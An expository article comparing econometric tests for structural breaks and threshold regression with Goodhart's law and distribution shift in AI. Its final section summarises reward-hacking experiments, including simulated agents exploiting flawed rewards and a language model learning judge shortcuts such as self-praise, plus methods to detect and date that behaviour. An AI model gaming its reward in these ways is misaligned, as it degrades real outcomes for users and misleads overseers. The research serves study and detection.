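# Structural breaks in econometrics compared with regime-change Goodhart effects and distribution shift in AI

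## What a structural break is and how econometricians test for one

A structural break is a lasting change, at some date, in the coefficients that link the variables of a regression. The term comes from econometrics, the branch of economics that fits statistical models to economic data. A structural break is one way that a relationship estimated on past data can stop holding after someone has come to rely on it. For example, a central bank might estimate from twenty years of data how far inflation falls when it raises interest rates, and then find that the same rise has half the effect.

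Artificial intelligence researchers face the same problem under other names. They often train or judge a system by a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the actual goal. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people or machines optimize for it. One of the law's several forms involves a boundary beyond which the proxy and goal relate differently, which seems much like a structural break. Distribution shift means that the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. Econometricians have spent more than sixty years building tests that detect a change in a relationship and estimate when it happened.

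Those tests use regression, which in its simplest form fits a straight line, y = a + bx, to pairs of observations. The regression coefficients are the fixed numbers in the equation, here the intercept a and the slope b, which is the change in y that goes with one more unit of x. A residual is the gap between an observed y and the value on the fitted line. Least squares, the standard method of fitting, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared residuals (RSS).

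### The Chow test

Suppose a researcher knows in advance when a change would have happened, because a law took effect or a war began. The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for this case in 1960. The researcher fits one line to the whole sample, then a separate line to the observations before the date and another to those after it. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the RSS never rises when the sample is split. What matters is whether it falls by more than chance would produce:

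$$F = \frac{(RSS_{all} - RSS_1 - RSS_2)/k}{(RSS_1 + RSS_2)/(n - 2k)}$$

Here n is the number of observations and k is the number of coefficients in each line. The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the denominator estimates the variance of the noise that remains after the split.

In an invented example, a chain of shops has 40 quarters of data on advertising and sales, and a rival entered the market halfway through. Each line has an intercept and a slope, so k = 2. A single line fitted to all 40 quarters leaves an RSS of 115, and separate lines for the quarters before and after the rival's entry leave 40 and 50. Splitting the data lowers the RSS by 25 and adds two coefficients, a reduction of 12.5 per added coefficient. Dividing the remaining 90 by 36 degrees of freedom gives an estimated noise variance of 2.5, so F is 12.5/2.5 = 5.0.

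If the coefficients did not change, and the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable throughout, F exceeds about 3.3 in 5% of samples and reaches 5.0 or more in about 1.2%. The researcher therefore rejects the hypothesis of constant coefficients and concludes that the relationship between advertising and sales has changed since the rival arrived. If the noise is more variable in one period than in the other, a version called the Wald test is safer, as Hansen advises in his forecasting lecture slides, *Structural Breaks* (2012).

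### When nobody knows the date

Suppose instead that the researcher had never heard of the rival, tried every quarter in turn and reported the one with the largest F. That F is still 5.0, but it is much weaker evidence of a break. With 40 observations, and the first and last 15% of the sample left out as is customary, the candidate dates run from quarter 6 to quarter 34, which makes 29 Chow tests. If those tests were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5% level by chance 77% of the time. They overlap heavily, since moving the split by one quarter changes little, so the true rate of false alarms is lower than 77% but still far above 5%.

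In 1960, Richard Quandt proposed using the largest statistic as the test itself. But nobody knew how large it tends to get when there is no break until 1993, when Donald Andrews worked out the distribution, as Schrimpf (2007) recounts in *Breaks and Cointegration*. Standard theory fails here because the break date is a parameter of the model only if a break exists, so under the hypothesis of no break there is no date to estimate.

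The result is the sup-F test, which takes the largest Chow statistic over all candidate dates and compares it with stricter critical values. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives the corrected table. Its entries must be divided by k, the number of coefficients tested, to be comparable with F. For two coefficients, with 15% of the sample trimmed from each end, the 5% critical value is 11.72, or 5.86 on the F scale. For a single date fixed beforehand, the same table gives 5.97, or 2.99 on the F scale (the large-sample counterpart of the 3.3 above). Trimming only 5% from each end widens the search and raises the F-scale critical value from 5.86 to 6.40.

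So the shop chain's statistic of 5.0 exceeds the critical value for a known date but not the one for a searched date, where it is almost exactly at the 10% critical value. Which test is right depends on whether the researcher chose the date before looking at the 40 observations, which can't be determined from the data.

Even the stricter critical values can be too lenient, because they hold for large samples. In small samples, according to Hansen, the test rejects the hypothesis of no break far too often. The lectures illustrate this with a seven-coefficient model of US GDP growth, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest Wald statistic is 27, just over the 1% critical value of 26.72, for a p-value of 0.008. Hansen then ran a bootstrap, which uses simulation instead of the table. It keeps the explanatory variables fixed, generates at least a thousand artificial outcome series with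 no break, and counts how often their largest statistic is at least as large as the real one. The p-value rose to 0.106, so the apparent break was no longer significant.

### Several breaks: the Bai–Perron method

Long series may break more than once. The standard tool for this case is a procedure that Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed from 1998 onward. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, a survey of the field, write the model with m breaks, and hence m + 1 regimes, as

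$$y_t = x_t'\beta + z_t'\delta_j + u_t, \qquad t = T_{j-1}+1, \dots, T_j$$

The coefficients β on the variables x are the same in every regime, the coefficients δ on the variables z take a new value in each regime j, and u is the noise. If every coefficient may change, the x term drops out. Holding some coefficients fixed, where there is good reason to, gives more precise estimates and more powerful tests.

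The estimated break dates are the ones that minimize the total RSS over all regimes. With one break, this is also the date that maximizes the Chow statistic. With more breaks, the number of possible combinations grows quickly: there are 156,849 ways to place three breaks in a series of 100 observations. But these combinations share many of the same segments, because a series of length T contains at most T(T + 1)/2 different ones, or 5,050 for T = 100.

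The researcher also sets a minimum segment length h, usually a fixed share of the sample, so that no regime rests on a handful of points. With h = 15 in a series of 100, only 3,741 segments are long enough to count. Kim and Qu (2026), in *Rbreak*, the manual for a software package, lay out the calculation, which is a dynamic programme (a method that builds the solution of a large problem from stored solutions of smaller ones):

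1. Fit a regression to every admissible segment and store its RSS.
2. For each possible end point n, find the best single break in the first n observations. This takes only additions and comparisons of numbers already stored.
3. For each n, find the best two breaks. Try each position j for the last break, and add the stored RSS of the best one-break arrangement up to j to the RSS of the segment from j + 1 to n. Keep the smallest total. Repeat for three breaks, and so on.
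4. For the last of the m breaks, do this once more with n equal to the full sample, and read off the dates.

The method works because, once the last break is fixed at j, the best placement of the earlier breaks depends only on the first j observations. It finds the exact minimum, and going from two breaks to five barely increases computing time.

Minimizing the RSS alone cannot determine the number of breaks, because adding a break never raises the minimum RSS as long as the segments remain long enough. Researchers can instead test no break against one, then one against two, and so on, stopping at the first test that fails to reject the smaller number. They can also choose the number of breaks that gives the lowest score on an information criterion, which combines the fit with a penalty for each estimated parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for instance, sets the penalty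 for each parameter at the logarithm of the sample size.

A sequential method that needs less computation finds one break, splits the sample there, and searches each part again. Casini and Perron report that it locates all the breaks correctly in large samples, though this isn't guaranteed for breaks in a linear trend. It also runs many tests, and the chance of a false alarm grows with each one. Cai and Zhou (2026), in *Recursive Multiple Change Point Detection of Nonstationary Time Series*, point out that an older F-test for deciding when to stop ignores this accumulation. Their procedure, built for shifts in an average, divides one overall significance level among segments in proportion to their length. With an overall level of 5%, a segment covering 40% of the data is tested at 2%. If there is no change, the chance of reporting one then stays near 5% in large samples.

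### How precisely a break can be dated

A longer sample does little to make the estimated date of a break more precise. Casini and Perron state that the estimated break fraction, which is the position of the break as a share of the sample, is consistent, but the estimated date is not. A consistent estimate converges on the true value as the sample grows. An estimate that misses the break by four observations is off by 4% of a sample of 100 but only 0.4% of a sample of 1,000, so the error in the fraction shrinks while the error in the date stays the same. Only observations close to the break carry information about exactly where it lies, and a longer series adds observations far from it.

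The approximate confidence interval that Bai derived in 1997 makes this concrete. Take the simplest case, a series whose average shifts by an amount δ, with independent noise of standard deviation σ. The 90% interval, in the version that Hansen gives, is then

$$\hat{T}_1 \pm 7.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The margin of error for an estimated break date does not depend on sample size. A shift of two standard deviations can be dated to within about two observations on either side, and a shift of one standard deviation to within about eight. For half a standard deviation, the margin is 31 observations, or nearly eight years each way in quarterly data. In large samples, the regression coefficients within each regime are estimated as precisely as if the researcher had known the break dates.

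For small breaks, even these intervals are too narrow and contain the true date less often than their stated confidence level. Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller proposed an alternative with more accurate coverage, but its intervals sometimes span the whole sample. In Hansen's GDP model, the estimated break date is the fourth quarter of 1980. Bai's method gives a 90% interval of 1979 to 1982, while the Elliott–Müller interval runs from the second quarter of 1981 to the second quarter of 2011 and so excludes the estimate itself. Hansen took the flat shape of the RSS curve around its minimum as a sign that the break was weak or absent. By contrast, the volatility of growth fell by about two thirds in 1983, and Bai's interval for that date covers only three quarters of a year, though the Elliott–Müller interval still runs from 1980 to 1993.

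### An application: US labor productivity

*The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001), the best-known introduction to these methods for economists, applies them to output per hour in US durable-goods manufacturing. At the time, forecasts of growth and tax revenue depended on whether productivity growth had shifted permanently. The paper uses monthly data from March 1947 to April 2001 and a simple model that regresses each month's growth rate on a constant and the previous month's growth rate.

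*US Labor Productivity*, from the strucchange package for the statistical language R, refits that model to Hansen's data by the Bai–Perron method and lists the break dates. The dates depend heavily on how many breaks one allows.

| Breaks allowed | Estimated dates | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −4,221 |
| 1 | December 1981 | −4,220 |
| 2 | July 1965, April 1991 | −4,213 |
| 3 | August 1956, November 1965, April 1991 | −4,207 |

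The best single break is in December 1981, but the best pair of breaks is in 1965 and 1991. The 1981 break reappears when the model allows four breaks. A routine that finds one break at a time would start with 1981, so it could not find the best pair without revising its first choice.

The two ways of choosing the number of breaks also disagree here. BIC is lowest with no break, though only by a point. But applying the Chow formula to the sums of squared residuals in the same output, with n = 650, gives an F of about 9.2 at December 1981. This is above the 1% critical value of about 7.8 for a break date found by searching. The sup-F calculation assumes that the noise is equally variable over five decades, which is doubtful for this sort of series, and BIC is known to penalize added breaks heavily in long samples. A fair reading is that something probably changed, by an amount small relative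 to the monthly noise, and that the date remains uncertain.

Broader productivity data give different break dates. Jimeno, Moral and Saiz (2006), in *Structural Breaks in Labor Productivity Growth*, used quarterly GDP per hour worked and placed the US breaks around 1973, when growth slowed, and between 1996 and 1997, when it recovered. They describe Hansen's study as strong evidence for the same two breaks in durable goods, but those dates do not fit well with the 1965 and 1991 breaks in the refitted series. Their results also suggest that a test for a single break can miss breaks. The sup-test did not reject stability for the United States, while the Bai–Perron tests pointed to at least one break. This is likely because growth fell and then recovered, so any single split leaves a mixture of fast and slow years on at least one side, and the two averages end up close together.

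### Limits of the tests

The tests above apply to data already collected; checking each observation as it arrives requires different methods. Because the tests compare two fitted lines, they need enough observations on both sides of the break date. They also assume that the coefficients change at a particular date, whereas in threshold regression they change when some variable crosses a boundary. Finally, the tests assume that the equation has the right form within each regime. Fitting a straight line to a smooth curve can produce an apparent break where there is only curvature.

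Andrews's critical values are also valid only if the distribution of the explanatory variables stays the same over the sample. Hansen showed in 2000 that if the average or spread of these variables shifts, the sup-test can give a large value even when the coefficients have not changed. The bootstrap described above corrects for this, provided the errors are not correlated over time.

Tests that search for a break date lose power near the end of the sample, which is the period forecasters care about most. At 15% trimming, a search through ten years of monthly data does not consider break dates in the last eighteen months, and a break shortly before that cut-off is hard to detect because so few observations follow it. In 2003, Andrews devised a separate test for breaks near the end of the sample. It compares how badly the model fits the last few observations with how badly it fits every earlier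 run of the same length. If few of the earlier runs fit as badly, the test suggests a recent break. Hansen applied it to the last three years of the GDP data, at eight forecast horizons and with two ways of weighting the errors. One of the sixteen p-values fell below 0.05, which is about what chance alone would give.

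## How closely the theory of breaks matches Goodhart effects and distribution shift

Goodhart's law covers several failures, and only some involve a change in the coefficients that link a proxy to its goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sorted these failures into four types in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They use G for the goal, M (for metric) for the proxy, and "regulator" for whoever does the optimizing.

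In regressional Goodhart, the proxy M is the goal plus noise, so selecting for high M also selects for high noise. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes M into a range where the relationship seen in ordinary data no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action changes the relationship, as when someone uses wind-speed data to site windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. Adversarial Goodhart comes from other agents pursuing their own goals. The usual example, possibly a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

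Regressional Goodhart is not a structural break. Suppose the measure M is the goal G plus noise, where G and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance. The expected value of G is then half of M at every level of M, so a regression of G on M in ordinary data gives a slope of one half, which still holds among the highest scorers. Extremal Goodhart, which has two forms, is the first type that resembles a structural break.

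### Extremal Goodhart: model insufficiency and regime change

In model insufficiency, one relationship holds everywhere, but the regulator uses a simplified version that is accurate only in the range where the data lay. In an invented example, the goal is G = M − 0.02M². A straight line fitted between M = 0 and M = 5 is never off by more than 0.1, because the squared term is small there. At M = 50, the same line predicts a goal of about 45, but the true value is zero. The relationship did not change between 5 and 50, and a more flexible equation fitted to enough precise data would have captured the curve.

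In regime change, the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary a, so that even a perfect understanding of the observed range is no help outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give this simple model:

$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a \end{cases}$$

They illustrate it with wind. An instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so the relationship between measured speed and damage changes at that point. This is a measurement error, but the process that generates the data can change too. Wind speed varies with height differently inside the atmospheric boundary layer, the air next to the ground, than above it.

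With a = 10, x = 0 and y = −8, the goal G rises with the proxy M up to 10, then falls to 3 at M = 11. Each further unit of M still adds one unit of G, so G returns to 10 at M = 18 and keeps rising. In regression terms, the intercept falls by 8 and the slope stays at 1. The last column of the table shows an alternative in which the slope changes instead, from 1 to −0.5.

| Proxy M | Goal G if the intercept falls by 8 | Goal G if the slope becomes −0.5 |
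|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 3 | 9.5 |
| 14 | 6 | 8 |
| 18 | 10 | 6 |
| 30 | 22 | 0 |

At M = 11 the intercept break looks far worse than the slope change. But the slope change, almost imperceptible at first, does more harm with every step, while a regulator who keeps optimizing eventually recovers the loss from the intercept break. The model as Manheim and Garrabrant wrote it therefore describes a temporary loss, unless something stops M from reaching 18. If the proxy can't exceed 15, for instance, maximizing it leaves the goal at 7.

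*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines this difference precisely. It classifies Goodhart effects by what happens to the average goal among cases where the proxy M exceeds a cut-off, as that cut-off rises. The effect is strong if the average goal falls to its minimum, and weak if it stays below some level short of its maximum. It is benign if the average goal still reaches its maximum even though the correlation between goal and proxy falls to zero. By these definitions, the slope change is a strong Goodhart effect. The intercept break is not a Goodhart effect in the limit, because beyond the boundary the goal and proxy are perfectly correlated and rise together indefinitely.

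### Sorting by the proxy instead of by date

Econometricians already had a model of this shape in threshold regression. Hansen (2000), in *Sample Splitting and Threshold Estimation*, worked out the statistical theory, and credits Howell Tong with an early version in which a series follows one equation or another depending on its own past values. With the proxy as both the explanatory variable and the threshold variable (the one that crosses the boundary), the model is

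$$G_i = \begin{cases} \alpha_1 + \beta_1 M_i + e_i & \text{if } M_i \le a \\ \alpha_2 + \beta_2 M_i + e_i & \text{if } M_i > a \end{cases}$$

where e is noise. Setting both slopes to 1, the intercepts to x and y, and the noise to zero gives Manheim and Garrabrant's formula exactly.

Estimating the boundary also works much like estimating a break date, with each observed value of the proxy M as a candidate. Hansen points out that if no two observations share the same value of the threshold variable, one can sort the data by that variable and apply the methods for breaks in time. The Chow and Bai–Perron procedures order observations by date, whereas here they are ordered by M.

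The critical values do not carry over so easily. Sorting by M gives the explanatory variable a trend, so Andrews's table for the sup-F test doesn't apply. Hansen's own method yields a confidence set for the boundary. For each candidate value γ, with S(γ) the RSS when the split is at γ, it computes

$$LR(\gamma) = n\,\frac{S(\gamma) - S(\hat{\gamma})}{S(\hat{\gamma})}$$

where γ̂ is the best-fitting candidate. If the noise is equally variable throughout, the 95% set contains every candidate for which this is at most 7.35. With 100 observations and a smallest RSS of 200, the set would contain each value of M whose RSS is no more than 214.7.

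Hansen's theory covers the intercept break in the table. It excludes the slope change because the two lines meet at the boundary there, so the goal bends without jumping. The slope change, which is the case that does lasting harm, therefore needs separate theory. It is also harder to see in noisy data because the lines are close together just past the bend.

### Covariate shift that looks like concept shift

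Machine-learning researchers distinguish covariate shift from concept shift, and the distinction shows where the analogy is inexact. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relationship between input and outcome stays the same. In concept shift, the relationship itself changes. In this comparison, the proxy is the input and the goal is the outcome.

A structural break in time is concept shift, because the same M goes with a different G after the break date. Regime-change Goodhart is covariate shift. In the worked example, G always equaled M when M was at most 10 and M − 8 when M was higher, and optimization changed only which values of M occurred.

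But an analyst who fitted one line to data with M below 10 would see it predict well for months, and then from one day on its predictions would be 8 too high. A Chow test on the data in time order would reject constant coefficients, and the estimated break date would be the day the optimizer passed 10. The analyst would be correct to infer that a single line no longer fits, but wrong to conclude that the world had changed.

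We can distinguish the two kinds of failure by returning the proxy M to a level it had before. If only the range of M has changed, the goal at M = 8 is 8 again. If the intercept has fallen for all values of M, the goal at M = 8 is zero. Returning M to its earlier level therefore repairs only the first kind of failure.

### Why no test can find an unvisited boundary

Suppose every observation so far has M at or below a. Every data point then follows G = M + x plus noise, so y has no effect on the data. The data are equally probable whether y equals x, in which case there is no boundary, or y is −8 or −800. Any test statistic calculated from the data alone therefore has the same distribution in all three cases. A test that falsely detects a boundary 5% of the time when there is none will also detect a boundary 5% of the time when there is one. A larger sample from the same range or a better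 test cannot improve this.

Hansen's theory requires candidate boundaries to lie strictly inside the range of values that the threshold variable takes, so it cannot find a boundary outside that range. Model insufficiency is easier to detect from a limited range, because data between 0 and 5 contain a faint trace of curvature that matters at M = 50 but no trace of a boundary at 10.

Once the optimizer has crossed the boundary, a few observations may be enough to detect the break if someone suspects where it lies. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 and three observations beyond 10 average 8 below a well-estimated line, their average is about 3.5 standard errors from the line. A general search for a break at an unknown point in 100 observations would miss it, because the customary trimming excludes splits that leave only three observations on one side.

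A long record helps locate the boundary only if the proxy spent time near it. *Threshold Regression with a Nearly Integrated Threshold Variable* (Chen and Stengos, 2026) studies threshold variables that wander like a random walk, as debt ratios and interest rates tend to. Such a variable is rarely near any fixed level. The number of observations near that level grows with the square root of the sample size, so a sample a hundred times longer gives about ten times as many useful observations. If the variable may never reach the threshold, the threshold can't be estimated consistently, and levels the variable seldom visited can't be ruled out. Trimming adds to the problem because it can remove the true threshold from the search. For a random walk that starts at the threshold, dropping the lowest and highest 15% of values does this about half the time.

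Manheim's essay *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats extremal failures as mistakes that can be avoided by detecting the change of regime and checking results externally before moving far outside the sampled range. Because detection has the limits described above, the checks have to include measurements of the goal itself at new values of M, in steps small enough that the first bad one causes only tolerable harm.

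### Breaks that the policymaker causes

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, stated the law in 1975 in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper on British monetary policy reprinted as Goodhart (1984). The paper covers the troubled years after the authorities adopted a new system, Competition and Credit Control, in 1971. The new system ended the big banks' agreement on interest rates and removed the ceilings on lending. Until then, economists could predict fairly well how much money people and firms would hold, given incomes, prices and interest rates.

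Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), from the Bank's Economic Section, measured how badly the predictions had failed. It fitted equations to quarterly data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. The forecasts for M3, a broad measure of money that includes time deposits, were too low in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of those by more than two standard errors. For M1, a narrow measure that excludes time deposits, only two errors were that large.

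The coefficients also changed. Each equation included the previous quarter's money stock, whose coefficient reflects how slowly people adjust their holdings. When Hacche extended the sample by five quarters, to the end of 1972, this coefficient rose from 0.64 to 1.01 in the M3 equation. An equation with a coefficient above 1 has no finite long-run solution. Hacche considered that the original equations might have been misspecified, but favoured structural change as the main explanation. The reform had allowed the big banks to compete for large deposits, which made M3 more attractive to hold. Including the interest rate on certificates of deposit from late 1971 lowered the coefficient to 0.82, though other coefficients still differed from their earlier values.

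That partial success shows that whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on which variables an equation contains. If deposit rates had always influenced holdings but had barely varied before 1971, the change would be only covariate shift for an equation that included those rates, but concept shift for one that left them out. Hacche thought the rates had begun to influence holdings when they previously had not, which is concept shift for either equation.

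A first-person account that appears to be Goodhart's, posted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the law as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. Central banks had tended to target whichever measure of money had the steadiest past relationship with national income, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures they chose. Some of that is regressional Goodhart, since the measure with the best record probably owes part of it to luck. Luck hardly explains eight large errors in ten quarters, with nine of the ten errors in the same direction. Hacche's evidence is about a reform that changed how banks behaved, so it is weaker support for the idea that targeting M3 broke the relationship. According to Hacche, the authorities at the time watched the money aggregates as indicators and did not control them directly.

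Manheim and Garrabrant do not assign this case to any of their types, and they say their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. By their definitions it is causal, because the regulator's action changed the relationship, and partly adversarial, because banks and depositors were pursuing their own interests. It does not look extremal. The M3 forecast was already significantly too low in the first full quarter after the reform, so the error did not follow a long climb in the proxy.

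Causal Goodhart therefore resembles a structural break more closely than regime change does. Its coefficients change at a date, for all values of the proxy. The regulator also knows the date of its own action, so a researcher can use the ordinary Chow test and doesn't have to search for the break date.

Robert Lucas gave a general reason for such breaks in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. People's behavior depends partly on the policy they expect, so coefficients estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and one point lower for each point of inflation above them. While people expect 2% inflation, the data follow the line u = 7 − π, where u is unemployment and π is inflation, so 4% inflation would seem to bring 3% unemployment. If the government tries to exploit this relationship by aiming for 4% inflation,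 and people come to expect 4%, the line becomes u = 9 − π and unemployment is 5% again. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, describes Goodhart's observation as a precursor of this critique, though Goodhart had no comparable theory behind it.

Not every relationship fails when policy changes, and econometricians can test whether a particular one has survived. A variable is super exogenous, in their terminology, if the coefficients that link it to the outcome stay the same when the process that generates the variable changes. In machine-learning terms, the policy change produces covariate shift and no concept shift. Hendry and Santos, in *An automatic test of super exogeneity*, developed a test that works in two stages:

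1. Model the policy variable on its own, with a separate indicator for each period (a variable equal to 1 in that period and 0 in all others), and keep the indicators that are significant. These mark the dates when policy shifted.
2. Add the same indicators to the equation for the outcome. If they are significant there too, the relationship did not survive the policy changes.

The test concentrates on shifts in averages, because changes that don't affect the average are hard to detect. It also covers only policy changes that have already happened. A proxy could pass the test after a dozen policy changes, all with M below 10, and still fail when M is 11.

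### Models that change what they predict

Lucas's problem recurs when people act on the output of a machine-learning model. Researchers call a prediction performative if releasing it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, if a lender charges more where its model predicts a higher risk of default, the higher charges can cause more defaults. Suppose the default rate is 4% plus half the rate the model last predicted. A model that predicts 4% produces a default rate of 6%. Retrained on the new data, it predicts 6% and produces 7%, then 7.5%, and so on towards 8%, where the prediction matches the outcome. A break test on the default series could find a shift after each release. The predictions converge because each extra point of predicted risk adds only half a point of defaults. If it added more than a full point, the predictions would keep rising by larger and larger steps.

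*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyzes people who game a model's inputs. A statistician fits a linear model to honest past data and publishes it. Later applicants falsify their inputs, at a cost, to raise their predicted scores, while the true relationship between honest inputs and outcomes stays the same. The paper works out how the model's coefficients must change to cancel the manipulation, and the required change depends on what falsification costs.

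If the cost depends on the absolute size of the change, every applicant raises the input by the same amount. Suppose the coefficient on the input is 2 and raising the input by m costs 2m². Each extra unit of m is worth 2 to the applicant, so everyone raises the input until the marginal cost, 4m, equals 2, at m = 0.5. All predictions are then too high by 2 × 0.5 = 1. Lowering the intercept by 1 corrects them, and the slope can stay at 2.

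If the cost of inflating an input depends on the percentage change, applicants with larger true inputs add more, so the slope has to fall. With a comparable cost function, the corrected slope b solves b + b²/4 = 2, so b is about 1.46. Applicants facing that slope inflate their inputs by about 37%. Since 1.46 times 1.37 is about 2, each prediction is the same as it would have been with true inputs.

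These are the two kinds of coefficient change that a Chow test is designed to detect, with the model's release as the known break date. Unlike the change that the regime-change formula describes, they affect applicants at every level of the input, including those far below any boundary.

The exact correction requires the statistician to know the cost of manipulation. Hennessy and Goodhart also note earlier work by Frankel and Kartik in which differences between agents make it impossible to remove all the bias. Even when the correction is perfect, applicants still bear the cost of falsification that gains them nothing, because anyone who stopped while others continued would get too low a score.

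## Training experiments in which a proxy stops tracking its goal

In controlled training experiments, researchers measure the goal as well as the proxy, so they can see whether the proxy fails abruptly, like a structural break, or gradually. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which the proxy is a numerical reward that a program adjusts its behavior to increase. Reward hacking means increasing the reward without improving the intended result, or while harming it. Two studies from 2022, on systems far weaker than today's, found evidence for different patterns of failure.

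### Sudden drops as models grow

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards for agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of many sizes on each flawed reward, then scored them by the intended, or true, reward. For five of the nine, the true reward fell as the models grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at some model size, a drop they call a phase transition.

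In one of the four cases, cars merge onto a highway. The intended goal was a short average commute, but the agent was rewarded for the average speed of all cars. Small models eased their cars into the traffic, slowing the others slightly. Larger models kept their cars stopped on the ramp. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car merges, all 21 travel at 22 meters per second. If it stays put, the other 20 travel at 25 and the average for all 21 is 23.8, so the reward is higher even though the stopped car never completes its commute.

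This resembles regime change, since results from agents that merge can't be used to predict commutes when an agent refuses to merge. The change happens as model size crosses a threshold, so the matching econometric tool is threshold regression. But Pan and colleagues identified the transitions from plots and the agents' behavior, without a break test. They also trained a limited number of sizes, so a drop between two neighboring sizes might look more gradual if they had trained sizes in between.

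In the fifth case, the true objective was to keep the total cost of treating a diabetic patient low, and performance on it declined with no transition as models got larger. Larger models lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which raised the total cost.

The correlation between proxy and true reward gave little warning of reward hacking. In most of the pairs that Pan and colleagues checked, the two were strongly positively correlated across repeated runs of a single agent, even for agents that hacked. This correlation only measures how the rewards vary between one agent's runs, so it can miss a loss in true reward that appears when one agent replaces another.

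Because the true reward is often unavailable in practice, the paper also introduces a detection task called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted agent of moderate ability and must decide whether another agent is acceptable or problematic. The task covers 74 agents in five groups, and 38 of the agents are problematic. The baseline detectors measure how much the two agents' choices of action differ in the same situations.

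Pan and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random problematic agent above a random acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. A detector based on the average difference (the Hellinger distance) scored 89% on one traffic task but only 55% on the merging task described above. Using the range of the differences instead raised the merging score to 71% and the COVID score from 60% to 88%, but lowered the score on another traffic task from 75% to 57%. All three detectors in the main comparison scored below 60% on at least one task, and a user would not know in advance which one to trust.

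### Smooth curves in language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied language models trained against a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, a large "gold" reward model replaced people and defined the goal. Smaller reward models, trained on 90,000 of its judgments in the main experiments, served as proxies. The study found no sudden drop in the gold model's scores as the language models were optimized against the proxies.

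They measured optimization by how far the distribution of answers had moved from the starting model's. The measure, d, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They compared two ways of optimizing. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. The gold reward R followed

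$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n, α is the initial gain per unit of d and β sets how fast the gain shrinks. The gold reward peaks at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, it peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers, and returns to its starting value at d = 4. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

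A smooth curve of this kind suggests model insufficiency more than regime change, because one equation with constant coefficients fits both sides of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They could not have made that prediction using data from only one side of a regime boundary.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, since optimization pushes answers outside the reward model's training data, but they do not choose between its two forms. The averages they report can't fully settle which form is responsible. Suppose that for each prompt the gold reward rises by 1 per unit of d up to a sharp boundary and falls by 1 per unit beyond it, and that the boundaries of different prompts are spread evenly between d = 0 and d = 4. The average over all prompts is then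 exactly d(1 − 0.25d), the smooth curve in the example above, even though the reward for each prompt changes direction abruptly.

Their remedy, training a fresh reward model at each of k equal stages, is consistent with the proxy diverging gradually from the goal. The reinforcement-learning formula predicts that this raises gold reward by βd log k if the constants stay the same at each stage. However, they warn that models able to manipulate the proxy deliberately might produce phase changes that break these trends.

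### Dating the onset within one training run

A closer analogue to a break date is the step at which a single model starts to hack during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL for locating it. In rubric-based training, an AI judge scores each answer against written criteria. Real judges have many overlapping biases, so Wang and colleagues added one known bias. A first judge gave a "clean" score, and a second added 0.5 if the answer contained a particular shortcut:

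$$\text{proxy} = \text{clean score} + 0.5 \times \text{shortcut}$$

The shortcuts were particular words, a fixed three-part format, a warm closing tone, and praise of the answer itself. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with each shortcut on two datasets, VerInstruct (general instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions). Six of the eight runs led to hacking, in which the proxy kept rising while the clean score fell or leveled off. The damage carried over to separate tests. Training on the medical data without a shortcut raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise shortcut lowered it to 36.1.

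They define onset as the point when the average gap between proxy and clean score has reached one threshold and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the shortcut has reached another. They tried three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), and took the most common result of the twelve combinations as the onset. The interval runs from the earliest result to the latest. It shows how much the onset depends on the thresholds but, unlike the intervals around a Bai–Perron break date, has no stated probability of containing a true value.

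| Run | Onset (step) | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 11 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 4 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 46 |
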